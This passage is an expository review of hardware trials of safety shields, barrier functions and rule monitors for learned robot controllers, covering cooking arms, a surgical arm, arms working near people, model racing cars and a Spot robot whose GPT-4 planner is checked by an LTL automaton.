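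A trial counted as a success if its robustness was above zero. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a robot that ran out of time and a robot that hit the grill would both count as failures.

Two methods that imitate human demonstrations did much worse, although each learned from 200 remote-controlled demonstrations per robot. Neither completed the cooking task. One occasionally succeeded at serving, and the other kept failing.

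The researchers also used the automaton to see where learning stalled, running the policy 30 times from each automaton state. Reaching for a position was the easiest skill. Turning the grill on and off took longer to learn because the robot receives no reward until the switch flips. Applying ketchup required the most steps and had a lower final success rate than the other stages because it demands large changes in position and orientation.

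### What happened on the robots

The researchers transferred the trained policies to the two physical robots without further learning. This was possible because a policy produces only a path for the hand, and the robot's own controller moves the joints to follow it. The article shows one execution of the whole task in a series of snapshots, and an accompanying film shows the physical robots.

Li and colleagues do not report how many physical runs they made, how many succeeded or failed, or how often the barrier functions changed a command on the real robots. The last figure matters most for judging the safety layer, because a policy trained for hours behind a barrier function may rarely output an unsafe command. The 30 trials per policy were all simulated, so they do not provide these figures for the real robots.

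An OptiTrack system, which locates markers with an array of cameras, tracked the grill, the ketchup and the three plates. It did not track the sausage or the bun, and the program treated their positions relative to the tracked objects as known. A webcam with object-recognition software estimated the probability that a finished hot dog was on the table.

The "customer" was a green plate, and the proposition *customer* became true when the tracking system found the plate inside a marked serving region. The system did not track people. Each policy received 45 numbers: seven for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, one for its gripper, one for the angle of the grill switch, one for the probability of a finished hot dog, and seven for each of the five tracked objects. None of these inputs represented a person or the other robot's arm.

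The obstacles were equally simple. A box limited how far each hand could move, and an ellipsoid around the grill marked the space the hand must not enter. In the project poster *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Belta (2023) gives the rule for Baxter as never getting close to the grill.

### The five assumptions in the kitchen

The experimenters largely took the specification for granted. Their consistency check can detect a task that contradicts the background knowledge, but a consistent specification may still leave out a harm. A "collision" means that one reference point on the robot's hand enters the ellipsoid. The researchers assume that collisions depend only on that point's position, so the rule ignores the hand's orientation, the elbow and whatever the gripper is holding, and an arm could obey it while its elbow knocked the ketchup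 off the table.

A smaller discrepancy concerns the grilling time. The article's English recipe calls for five minutes, but the corresponding formal condition contains the number 600, and Belta's poster gives the wait as 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The mismatch is harmless when grilling a sausage, but a similar one in a safety limit would matter because the automaton enforces the number in the formula, even if its author intended a different one.

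The experimental setup made most of the labelling easy. Motion capture supplied the positions of the main objects, and the system had to recognise a green plate, which is much easier than recognising a person who wants food. The trial did test the labelling that relied on the webcam, because the software could have mistaken an empty bun for a finished hot dog, and the experimenters would probably have noticed Baxter serving it. They published no error rate for this labelling.

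The motion model also held largely because of how the demonstration was set up. The grill did not move, and the barrier functions predicted only the motion of the robot's own hand and gripper, so they would not have accounted for a person reaching across the table.

The trial provides less information about timing than about any other assumption. Li and colleagues describe the barrier-function calculation as highly efficient but do not report the delays from the cameras, the calculation or the motors. Placing a sausage on a grill also doesn't require precise timing, so a delay of a tenth of a second would hardly be noticeable.

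Only a run on the physical robots could test whether the arms carried out the approved commands. The barrier functions act on a planned path, and the researchers acknowledge that the result depends largely on how closely the robot follows it. If the path passes one centimetre from the ellipsoid and the arm strays by two, the hand can enter the forbidden space while every calculated barrier value stays positive. The completed run shows that the arms followed their paths closely enough to handle plates and a ketchup bottle, but without measured deviations it does not establish how wide a margin around the grill would have been safe.

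### Limits and later work

Li and colleagues name the simplified motion as the main limitation. Their policies plan in ordinary space and ignore the arm's joints, and the barrier functions assume linear dynamics. They propose a version that controls the joints directly, and note that barrier functions can handle more complicated dynamics. The automaton can also grow quickly as formulas become more complex. If it contains loops, the reward may work badly, because the reward always encourages the robot to make the next transition, even one that leads back to an earlier state.

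Sheeley reports that Belta, who led the project, considers it a proof of concept for a general method and hopes to see the method applied to tasks such as autonomous driving. "Proof of concept" is a fair description of the hardware result, which shows that one formula can supply rewards and safety limits for two real arms, and that a policy trained with those rewards and limits can complete a long task outside the simulator.

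Later researchers have mostly worked on the mathematics. Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, credit Li and co-authors with the first use of barrier functions in learning guided by TLTL, but object that the language covers only finite runs, so it cannot express a patrol that must continue indefinitely. They also drop the assumption that the motion model is completely known. Their method estimates the unknown part from data, so the safety guarantee holds with high probability instead of absolutely.

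Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, criticise the simulated forerunner for only keeping the robot within safe regions and for lacking explicit time windows. Such a layer can keep a robot out of a room, but it cannot make the robot reach its charger within ten minutes. Their own barrier functions can enforce such deadlines, even when the charger moves. They demonstrate this in simulation with an omnidirectional robot.

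*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025), a more recent automaton-guided method, has run on a physical arm without a barrier function. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi train a neural network to predict whether an action will eventually break a safety rule, and restrict the policy to actions that the network rates as safe. They chose this partly because shields usually require a discrete abstraction or known dynamics. The drawback is that the proof covers only what the network converges to after unlimited training, in a world with finitely many states.

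Their UR5e, an arm with six joints, had to visit three positions in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. The researchers report that they then deployed it successfully on the real arm, but again they don't give the number of runs. They had matched the simulated cabinet exactly to the real one, and the policy chose its actions from the state of the simulation. They leave partial observability and mismatches between simulation and reality to future work.

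## A flexible surgical arm with restricted actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites one robotics application, a thin, bendable arm for keyhole surgery. In *Towards Safe Control of Continuum Manipulator Using Shielded Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the physical arm and tested it with weights on its tip, against foam and against a plastic rod. Their shield shortens the arm's movements near the target, which makes them more accurate. It has no automaton and no definition of an unsafe state.

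### The arm and its training

The flexible part of the arm is 30 millimetres long and 8 millimetres wide, with a central channel for a camera or forceps. Four motors pull on cables to bend it, one pair up and down and the other from side to side.

Such arms are hard to model because they deform under a load or when they touch tissue. Ji and colleagues therefore used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-term reward of each available action. They trained one network for each pair of motors. At every step, each network chooses one of four cable movements, 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres in either direction. The reward rises as the tip gets closer to its target, with an extra point for each step closer and a deduction for each step away. The reward does not account for tissue, force or collisions.

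The two smaller networks were trained on the physical arm in 50 minutes, over 100 attempts to reach one point in free space. A single network for all four motors took 150 minutes to make the same number of attempts and had not learned the task by the end. The two smaller networks continued to learn during the later tests.

### How the shield changes an action

Ji and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Alshiekh and co-authors for the idea of shielding, and their shield likewise sits between the learner and the motors. The calculation is different, however. When the tip is more than 2 millimetres from its target, the shield passes on every action unchanged. Within 2 millimetres, it limits the cable movement to

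largest movement = 0.1 × distance to target,

with a minimum of 0.05 millimetres. At 2 millimetres the limit is 0.2, which is the normal maximum. At 1 millimetre it is 0.1, and from 0.5 millimetres inwards it stays at 0.05. The shield scales the four available movements to fit the limit and carries out the one that corresponds to the network's choice.

The shield therefore never changes the direction of movement. If the network steers the tip toward an artery, the arm still goes there, in smaller steps near the target and at full speed elsewhere. The shield has no information about the artery, because its only inputs are the chosen action and the distance to the target. Ji and colleagues set the 2-millimetre threshold by trial and error. With a larger threshold the arm took more steps to reach the target, and with a smaller one it oscillated around the target.

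This shield does not meet even Hu and colleagues' broader definition, which requires a safe set and a fallback policy but no automaton.

### Errors in the physical tests

Ji and colleagues report most results as root-mean-square errors, a type of average that gives extra weight to large deviations.

| Physical test | Error of the learned controller | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, square and figure of eight in free space | 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24 mm with the shield | 0.68, 0.54 and 0.71 mm without the shield |
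| Circle and square with 30 g on the tip | 0.32 and 0.29 mm | 0.68 and 0.53 mm with a model-based controller |
| Two straight lines across foam | 0.31 and 0.35 mm with the shield | Larger errors without the shield and with the model-based controller |
| Circle while a rod presses on the arm, twice | At most 0.45 and 0.62 mm with the shield | None |
| Circle and square with a thinner arm carrying 10 g | 0.41 and 0.45 mm with the shield | 1.22 and 2.14 mm with the model-based controller |

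The weights were heavy for an arm that weighs 8 grams. In the foam test, the arm also tried to reach each of three points 20 times. Its largest error, 0.90 millimetres, came early in the attempts at the hardest point, and the error then declined. The rod pressed on the middle of the arm with a force of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object, for about 100 seconds each time. For the traced shapes, Ji and colleagues do not report how many times the arm repeated each one or how much the results varied.

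The free-space test provides the clearest evidence that the shield helps. The tip strayed up to 4.79 millimetres from the figure of eight without the shield and up to 0.36 millimetres with it. The tests with weights used a different controller for comparison, so they do not isolate the shield's contribution. The rod test had no comparison.

### Accuracy is only part of safety

All these errors measure the tip's distance from its intended position. In surgery, a deviation of nearly 5 millimetres could injure a patient if a blood vessel lies beside the target. The errors don't measure whether the side of the arm presses on tissue, which can happen even when the tip is in exactly the right place.

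The arm did well in the rod test because its tip kept to the circle during the collision. To keep the tip on course against an obstacle, a controller may have to pull harder on the cables, which can increase the force on the obstacle. A sensor on the rod measured this force, but the controller did not receive the readings. Ji and colleagues leave adding contact force to the shield for future work.

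They also obtained accurate position data by tracking markers on the arm with an external camera, which would have no view of the tip inside a patient. The five assumptions behind a shield's guarantee hardly apply here, because the arm has no safety specification. The trials support a claim about precise control but do not test whether a shield can prevent a defined harm.

### A shield that stops the arm before contact

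*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that formally guarantees that an arm working near people comes to a complete stop before a person can touch it. The shield uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a person or robot could occupy within a given time.

The policy chooses a new joint target five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. In each cycle, the shield plans a short movement toward the target, followed by an emergency stop along the same path. It then calculates the space the arm would sweep through before coming to rest and the space each part of the person's body could reach in that time. If these spaces do not overlap, the arm makes the short movement. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop the shield verified in the previous cycle.

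Suppose the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop. The shield assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, so a hand could travel up to 40 centimetres in that time. The arm may keep moving only if the hand is more than 40 centimetres plus a margin for measurement error from the arm's braking path.

The proof has the same structure as the one for an automaton-based shield. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every permitted movement leaves it with a verified way to stop. Because the shield needs only one way to stop at a time, it does not have to calculate a whole winning region in advance or divide the room into cells. The proof assumes that sensors locate the person within a known error, that the arm follows its planned path exactly and that the speed limit holds. A quick swat with the hand can exceed 2 metres per second.

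Thumm and Althoff tested this shield only in simulation. The simulated person replayed a single motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and starting time, and could not react to the robot. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded policy hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, the moving arm never hit the person, but the person walked into the stationary arm, which the safety rule allows, in about 10% of episodes. Both policies reached the target about 65% of the time.

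In another task, the person blocked the shortest route. The shielded policy learned to go around, but the unshielded policy never did and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

### Later trials on real arms

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues later tested the stopping method on a physical Schunk arm and compared it with a successor, SARA shield, which permits contact with a moving arm if the impact energy stays below pain and injury limits. For a hand that the arm could trap against a table, the limit is 0.49 joules for a blunt tool and 0.02 joules for a sharp edge. At the effective mass of 4.3 kilograms that they calculated for one test, these limits correspond to about 48 and 10 centimetres per second.

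In the human trials, a person did tasks such as stacking blocks while the arm repeated a preset pick-and-place path, with no learned policy proposing its movements. With the stopping method, the arm covered 56% of the distance an unshielded arm would have covered, compared with 94% with SARA shield. These figures measure efficiency, and Thumm and colleagues don't report how many contacts or emergency stops occurred in these sessions.

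The experimenters tested the successor's safety separately, without people. The arm pressed against a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. All 100 measurements stayed below the limits. The experimenters entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so the test covered the timing and execution of the slowdown but not the sensors' ability to locate a person.

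The arm also struck a pendulum 145 times, and the energy of the pendulum's swing never exceeded the limit. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the arm's energy was within the limit too. That doesn't follow from conservation of energy, which guarantees only that the pendulum gains no more energy than the arm had. The arm may have had more energy than it delivered to the pendulum.

The safety controller in *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) also had a stopping mode. In the study, 18 people took a screwdriver from a Franka arm, and 94% preferred the new planning method to an older one. The study measured whether people liked the robot's behaviour, so this result is no evidence about the shield.

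*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) combined this type of shield with diffusion policies on a real arm. These learned policies produce a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed a person with a fork. The sorting task permitted no contact with a moving arm, and the other two permitted only gentle contact.

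Römer and colleagues' shield slows or stops the arm along the path the policy chose. A barrier function can push the arm off that path, into positions that never occurred in the policy's training data. In simulation, policies with the shield completed about 70% of their tasks on average, compared with 4% for a barrier function and 91% for an unshielded controller. On the real arm, they report 37% better task success than with safety filters that change the path. These results are good evidence that a shield with a formal guarantee need not ruin a learned policy, but they don't show how often the shield prevented an injury.

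### Different mechanisms under the same name

Two components can change an action in almost the same way but offer very different protection. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) also shorten an arm's movement without changing its direction, but they derive the limit from nearby obstacles. Their program samples 1,024 joint positions near the current one and checks each for collisions in a virtual copy of the scene. It cuts the parts where collisions occur out of the region around the current position until a statistical test passes, then shortens any movement that would leave the remaining region. With their settings, the test gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region involves a collision. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on hardware, for scenes in which objects hardly move.

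| Shield | When it changes an action | What the arm does instead | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton-based shield | The action could lead to a violation in a finite model | A safe action | The robot never violates the specification |
| Ji and colleagues | The tip is within 2 mm of its target | A shorter movement in the same direction | None concerning safety |
| Thumm and Althoff | A person could reach the arm before it stops | A verified stop | The arm is at rest during any contact |
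| SARA shield | A possible contact would exceed the energy limit | Braking along the same path | Impact energy stays below the limit |
| Beaudin and colleagues | The movement would leave the sampled region | A shorter movement in the same direction | Collisions make up only a small part of the region, with high confidence |

A hardware success with one of these shields is therefore weak evidence for the others. The Schunk trials show that a computer can check an arm's path about 167 times a second and slow the arm in time. They did not test the labelling or the finite model that an automaton-based shield would also need. The reachability shields can stop an arm before it hits a customer, but they keep no record of past events, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "do not serve until a customer has arrived".

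## A one-tenth-scale racing car with a verified controller

Nobody appears to have published a trial of an automaton-based shield on a small car. The car in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues is simulated, and its shield uses the car's exact position to calculate the distance to each wall. Researchers have tested related methods on the F1/10, or F1Tenth, a model racing car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car.

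This is the most useful of these tests for judging shields, although the car had no shield. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, proved several learned controllers safe in a model of a corridor, then drove the car in a real corridor of the same dimensions. One of the proven controllers hit a wall in all ten of its runs there, until the researchers covered the reflective surfaces.

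### Shields without an automaton

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a policy from scratch on a physical F1/10 car while a supervisor blocked unsafe steering. They divided a map of the track into 2.5-centimetre squares and the car's heading into 41 segments. With nine steering angles as the available actions, they found the safe states by much the same backward calculation as for the wet floor. An automaton would add almost nothing for a rule as simple as "never leave the track". The main difference from a safety game is the lack of an opponent, because the model gives each steering angle exactly one outcome, which leaves out skids.

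If the policy's choice would take the car out of the safe set, the supervisor steers toward the centre line instead, without checking that this keeps the car in the safe set. The calculation proves that every safe state has a safe steering angle, but not that the fallback controller will choose one.

The car drove two training laps at 2 metres per second, about 80 seconds of driving, without a crash. The rewards recorded on the car show that the shield intervened often at first and rarely by the end, so the trial tested the shield. The trial covered one policy on one mapped track.

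*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a shield that calculates where the car could go in the next two seconds and makes the smallest change to the policy's command that avoids every obstacle. On a real F1/10 car, the unshielded policy hit an obstacle, and the shielded one drove around it to the goal. The paper shows one run of each and doesn't report how many runs were made. The car's speed was limited to 0.5 metres per second, so it could travel 7 centimetres in the 0.14 seconds that each correction took to compute on average.

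*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a similar calculation to decide when a safety controller should take over from the learned one. The researchers chose not to verify the safety controller formally.

### The car, its lidar and the corridor

Ivanov and colleagues trained neural networks to steer the car and tried to prove, before any driving, that each network would keep it away from the walls. Nothing checked the network's commands during a run.

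The car can reach 40 miles per hour, but the researchers fixed the throttle so that it reached about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor input was lidar. Ten times a second, the network converted the measured distances into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but most of the networks received only 21 of them.

The model of the corridor consists of straight hallways joined by right-angled turns. Four numbers describe the car: two for its position, one for its speed and one for its heading. The model assumes that the car never slips sideways. It calculates each lidar reading from geometry:

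reading = distance to wall / cos(angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall).

If a ray meets a wall head-on at 0.75 metres, a ray 80 degrees to the side travels 4.32 metres to reach the same wall. Turning the car by one degree changes the first reading by about a tenth of a millimetre and the second by 40 to 50 centimetres. A proof has to cover every heading the car might have, so rays almost parallel to a wall introduce a lot of uncertainty. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and each possibility needs its own calculation, so the work grows exponentially with the number of rays.

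### The proof and its limits

The property to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one turn and get about halfway along the next hallway.

A program called Verisig translates the neural network into equations of the same kind as those for the car's motion. A second program then calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the modelled car can reach. If this set never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall, the property is proved. The set is always somewhat too large, so a failed proof does not mean that the controller is unsafe. To keep the set small, the researchers divided the starting strip into slices at most half a centimetre wide and verified each one separately. For the controllers that passed, each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours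 on average.

Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. For four others, the calculation ran out of time, and for the last one the software crashed. With 41 rays, the calculation finished for 98 of 100 slices of one network. With 61 rays, it finished for none of the networks. The limit was around 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan.

### The runs in the real corridor

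The researchers drove all twelve of the 21-ray controllers, including the five without a proof. Each controller made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor left as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The proven property requires 30 centimetres of clearance, so some runs counted as safe may have violated it.

The table groups the results by proof and by training method. DDPG and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms, and TD3 is a later version of DDPG designed to make training more stable.

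| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proof completed (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proof completed (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All (12) | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the corridor's surfaces covered, controllers with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%. These figures do not show the strong correlation between verification and safe performance that Ivanov and colleagues report. The results do suggest that the model was fairly accurate when the lidar worked properly, since controllers trained entirely in simulation usually completed the turn.

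With the surfaces uncovered, the training algorithm mattered much more than the proof. The DDPG controllers crashed in 38 of 60 runs and the TD3 controllers in 6 of 60. The two DDPG controllers with a completed proof did worse than the four without one.

### Missing walls

A shiny surface can deflect a lidar ray, giving the same reading as if nothing were there. The scan then has a gap where the wall should be, and a network trained on clean scans may steer toward the gap.

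There is good evidence that these faults caused most of the crashes. Covering the reflective surfaces reduced crashes from 44 to 11, with the same controllers and corridor. The researchers also reproduced the pattern in simulation by deleting five rays around the turn. Four controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of 10 real runs in the uncovered corridor. Ivanov and colleagues also blame lidar faults for the 11 crashes in the covered corridor, but they do not give a cause for each one.

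Only the labelling assumption failed, out of the five. The network took distances as input rather than true or false propositions, but the proof still relied on a fixed relation between the readings and the walls, which a deflected ray broke.

The specification was adequate for an empty corridor, where the car could hit only the walls. The simple motion model ignored sideways slip, but the researchers found that this made little difference at these speeds, and the covered runs support that finding. They largely took timing and execution for granted. They do not report how long the car took to respond to a scan or how accurately the wheels followed commands, so a late or inaccurate turn could have contributed to some of the crashes.

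### A shield with the same lidar

A shield would have had no reason to intervene if it had relied on the same faulty readings. Suppose a wall is half a metre ahead and the lidar returns its maximum reading, 5 metres. Under the distance rule for the simulated lidar-guided robot, with the same robot dimensions as before, the longest permitted step would rise from 0.4 to 4.9 metres, unless another ray still detected the wall. The scan would show free space where the wall is, so the controller would steer towards it and the shield would allow the move.

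The two shields tested on F1/10 cars are exposed to this fault in different ways. The one that projects commands onto safe ones builds its obstacles from lidar points, so it does not treat a surface that returns no points as an obstacle. Its guarantee allows for errors in measuring the car's own state, within limits derived from recorded drives, but these limits do not cover a wall that the lidar fails to detect.

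Evans and colleagues' supervisor gets the wall positions from a stored map, so a deflected lidar ray cannot make a wall disappear. But it estimates the car's position on that map from lidar and the car's measured motion, so enough bad rays could shift the estimate and make the supervisor check the wrong cell. The map also omits anything placed on the track after the map was made.

A designer could make a shield less vulnerable by using more of the 1,081 rays, since the shield does not have to be small enough for Verisig. This would help only if some of the extra rays returned correctly. The shield could also treat a maximum reading as "unknown" instead of "free", but a long empty hallway produces maximum readings too, so the shield might keep stopping the car where there is nothing to hit. A designer could also add a sensor that does not fail on the same surfaces.

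In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that predicts collisions of an F1/10 car even when its controller receives unfamiliar inputs. They assume that the monitor receives error-free information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles. This separates monitoring from perception, but a monitor or shield on a real car has to handle both.

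### Later work on the lidar faults

Members of the original team have returned to the problem several times. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained six new controllers and simulated each 50,000 times with each of three lidar models. The first model was accurate except for slight noise, the second lost five random rays in each run, and the third was a neural network trained to imitate the real recordings. The researchers compared the safety margin each controller kept in all but the worst 10% of runs. All six margins were positive with the first lidar model and negative with the other two.

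Performance in simulation with accurate lidar also poorly predicted performance with faults, so using it to choose a controller could mean choosing the wrong one. The controller with the best margin under accurate lidar had the worst margin under the imitation of real lidar, and the best controller under the imitation had ranked fifth of six under accurate lidar.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, included the faults in the proof. They used recordings of 115 real runs to train a network that predicts which rays will be lost at each position and heading. In simulation with this fault model, four of the original controllers were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% in reality. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers used all the recordings for training and kept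 none for testing. They also describe all four controllers as already verified, although the 2019 results list two of them as unfinished.

They then added a second network that repairs the scan before it reaches the controller, and proved that one of the four controllers, with this repair, takes the turn safely despite the modelled faults. The proof required 8,236 separate calculations, averaging about three hours each. It covers faults that follow the learned pattern for that corridor. Waite and colleagues did not drive the car with the repaired scans and list an experiment on a real vehicle as future work.

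The most recent study from this line of work replaces a model of the faults with statistical limits on their effect. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, measured the car's perception errors in different parts of the corridor and found that they were largest near the corner. They calculated a separate limit for each region and used these limits in a proof that holds with 95% confidence. In one of their best results, the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls. The 4,000 runs behind the limits appear to be simulated, and the confidence level applies only to new runs drawn from the same conditions. A metal door that was not there when the data were collected could cause larger errors than the proof allows.

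## A four-legged robot following household rules

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) let a language model direct Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, while an automaton checked every action the model proposed. Of the physical trials described so far, this one comes closest to the shield from the first section because it has rules in LTL, an automaton that tracks them and a component that blocks actions. The rules, such as "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book", concern the order of errands.

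### From English to a checked formula

A person writes each rule in English, and the language model GPT-4 helps translate it. The model first picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, and a program matches each phrase with the most similar entry in a list of known objects. The model then translates the sentence with letters in place of those phrases, and the program replaces the letters with the matched objects.

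In the paper's own illustration, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" first becomes "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". The final formula is

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer).

The formula replaces "fish" with "salmon" and "fridge" with "freezer", so it would enforce the wrong rule in a kitchen that has both appliances. The operator U also requires the salmon to reach the freezer eventually, even if the robot never touches the pie. For the "before" rules on the robot, Yang and colleagues used a weaker version, W, which drops that requirement.

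An LTL expert then checks every formula. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Greenman and co-authors that checking a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts. After the check, a program joins all the rules with "and" and converts them into a single automaton. In a later design, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), a language model also generates the rules.

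### How the automaton tests an action

In the published example, Spot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf while following ten rules. Two of them are

¬grabbed(book) W switched_on(coffee machine)

G(on_shelf(book) → F at(television)).

The arrow means "if … then". Under the first formula, the robot may not pick up the book until the coffee machine is on. Under the second, it must visit the television after the book has reached the shelf.

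Before each action, the monitor works out which propositions the action would change, including any that change along the way. When Spot walks from the bookshelf to the bedside table, for example, it passes a lamp and a hallway, and both count as visits. The monitor runs these changes through the automaton and blocks the action if they would lead to a trap, like the one in the hot-dog serving rule.

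| Proposed action | Coffee machine rule | Television rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the book | Broken, because the machine is off | No visit due | Blocked |
| Walk to the coffee machine and touch it | Satisfied from now on | No visit due | Allowed |
| Go back and pick up the book | Satisfied | No visit due | Allowed |
| Put the book on the shelf | Satisfied | Visit due | Allowed |
| Finish the task | Satisfied | Visit still due | Blocked |
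| Walk to the television | Satisfied | Visit made | Allowed |

The television rule, like the charger rule in the first section, sets a goal that Spot could put off forever without breaking the rule. Yang and colleagues therefore treat finishing as an action, which the monitor allows only when no errands remain.

The monitor can stop the language model from declaring the task complete, but it cannot make the robot move. One rule from the simulated tests requires a robot that opens the fridge to close it later. This rule would allow the robot to leave the fridge open for an hour. If the battery ran out during that hour, the robot would have broken the rule without proposing any action the monitor could block.

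The meaning of the television formula also depends on how long *on_shelf* stays true. If it stays true for as long as the book is on the shelf, the formula requires another television visit after each moment the book is there, so Spot can finish only at the television. In the published run Spot finished at a statue, so the researchers presumably treated *on_shelf* as true only at the moment Spot put the book down. An expert who didn't know this convention could approve the formula while misunderstanding what it requires.

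Yang and colleagues did not solve a safety game, so the monitor can let the robot reach a position from which it cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. Another of the ten rules allows at most three visits to the hallway. Suppose Spot has used all three and can reach the television only through the hallway. The automaton contains no floor plan, so a visit to the television still counts as possible. The monitor would then block both the walk to the television and any attempt to finish. Solving a safety game that included the floor plan would have ruled out the hallway crossing that cut Spot off from the television.

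### How a refusal leads to a new plan

When the monitor blocks an action, the program asks GPT-4 to explain why, giving it the rules in English, the actions so far, the blocked action and the propositions that action would have changed. The program then adds the explanation, as an error message, to the instructions of the language model that plans the robot's actions, and the model proposes a new action. Without this message, the model's instructions would be unchanged and it would probably propose something similar.

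The monitor refused the planner four times during the book delivery. The planner first tried to send Spot to the bedside table before the bookshelf, which another rule forbids. It then tried to pick up the book with the coffee machine off. After delivering the book, it tried to finish, but the error message listed two remaining tasks, visiting the television and putting the mail on the office table. The message omitted a visit to the statue, which had been required since Spot walked through the hallway. The planner completed the two listed tasks and tried to finish again, and the monitor refused a fourth time.

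The incomplete explanation led to an extra attempt but not to a violation, because the automaton blocks actions and GPT-4 only explains why. Refusals still take time and computing power. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak planner may need many attempts before a checker accepts its plan. The paper used feedback from a formal checker to train language models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. After training, these models solved 70.5% to 76% of the test problems, so a checker would still reject many of their plans.

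### Results in simulation

Yang and colleagues first tested the system in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, with 20 tasks and one to five rules per task. The rules in the Four Room tests were only about visits to rooms. The Mobile Manipulation tests added rules about objects, and each home had about 105 objects. The simulator provided whether each proposition was true or false. The planner also received an example showing the correct actions for the same task, so the main difficulty was following the rules.

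A run counted as successful if it reached the goal and as safe if it broke no rule.

| System | Four Room | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the rules | 90% successful, 38% safe | 94% successful, 30% safe |
| Rules in the prompt | 100%, 56% | 100%, 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, with wording checked by experts | 100%, 54% | 96%, 62% |
| Automaton with unchecked formulas | 76%, 84% | 88%, 94% |
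| Automaton with expert-checked formulas | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

The 100% safety rate is expected when the formulas and the truth values are correct, so the results with unchecked formulas are more informative. Only the formulas differed between the last two rows, so translation errors account for the lower safety rates of 84% and 94%. These errors also reduced the success rate, probably because some incorrect formulas blocked actions the task required.

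GPT-4 translated rules less accurately in the Four Room tests, although their rules use simpler language. Rules that limit the number of visits may be one reason. LTL has no numbers, so the formula for "you can visit hallway at most three times" has to spell out each visit, mentioning the hallway 13 times. In the paper's sample tasks, two of the five Four Room rules limit visits, compared with one of the five Mobile Manipulation rules. Yang and colleagues do not report which kinds of rule GPT-4 mistranslated.

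### Results on the robot

For the physical trials, Yang and colleagues set up an indoor area with 23 objects and landmarks, which Spot scanned in advance. They defined two tasks, gradually increased the number of rules for each to ten, and ran each task twice.

The study compared the automaton with two other systems. One received the rules in its prompt. The other, Code as Policies, had the language model write a complete Python program for the task in advance, with the rules included as comments.

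| System | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% |
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |

The gap widened as the researchers added rules. With fewer than five rules, the safety rate was 75% for the system with rules in its prompt and 70% for Code as Policies. With more than five, the rates fell to 0% and 40%. The comparison of success rates is less fair to Code as Policies, because the other two systems had a program that identified the physically possible actions at each step.

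In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The two comparison systems attempted the task anyway and broke rules. The system with the automaton detected the conflict and abandoned the task without breaking any rules.

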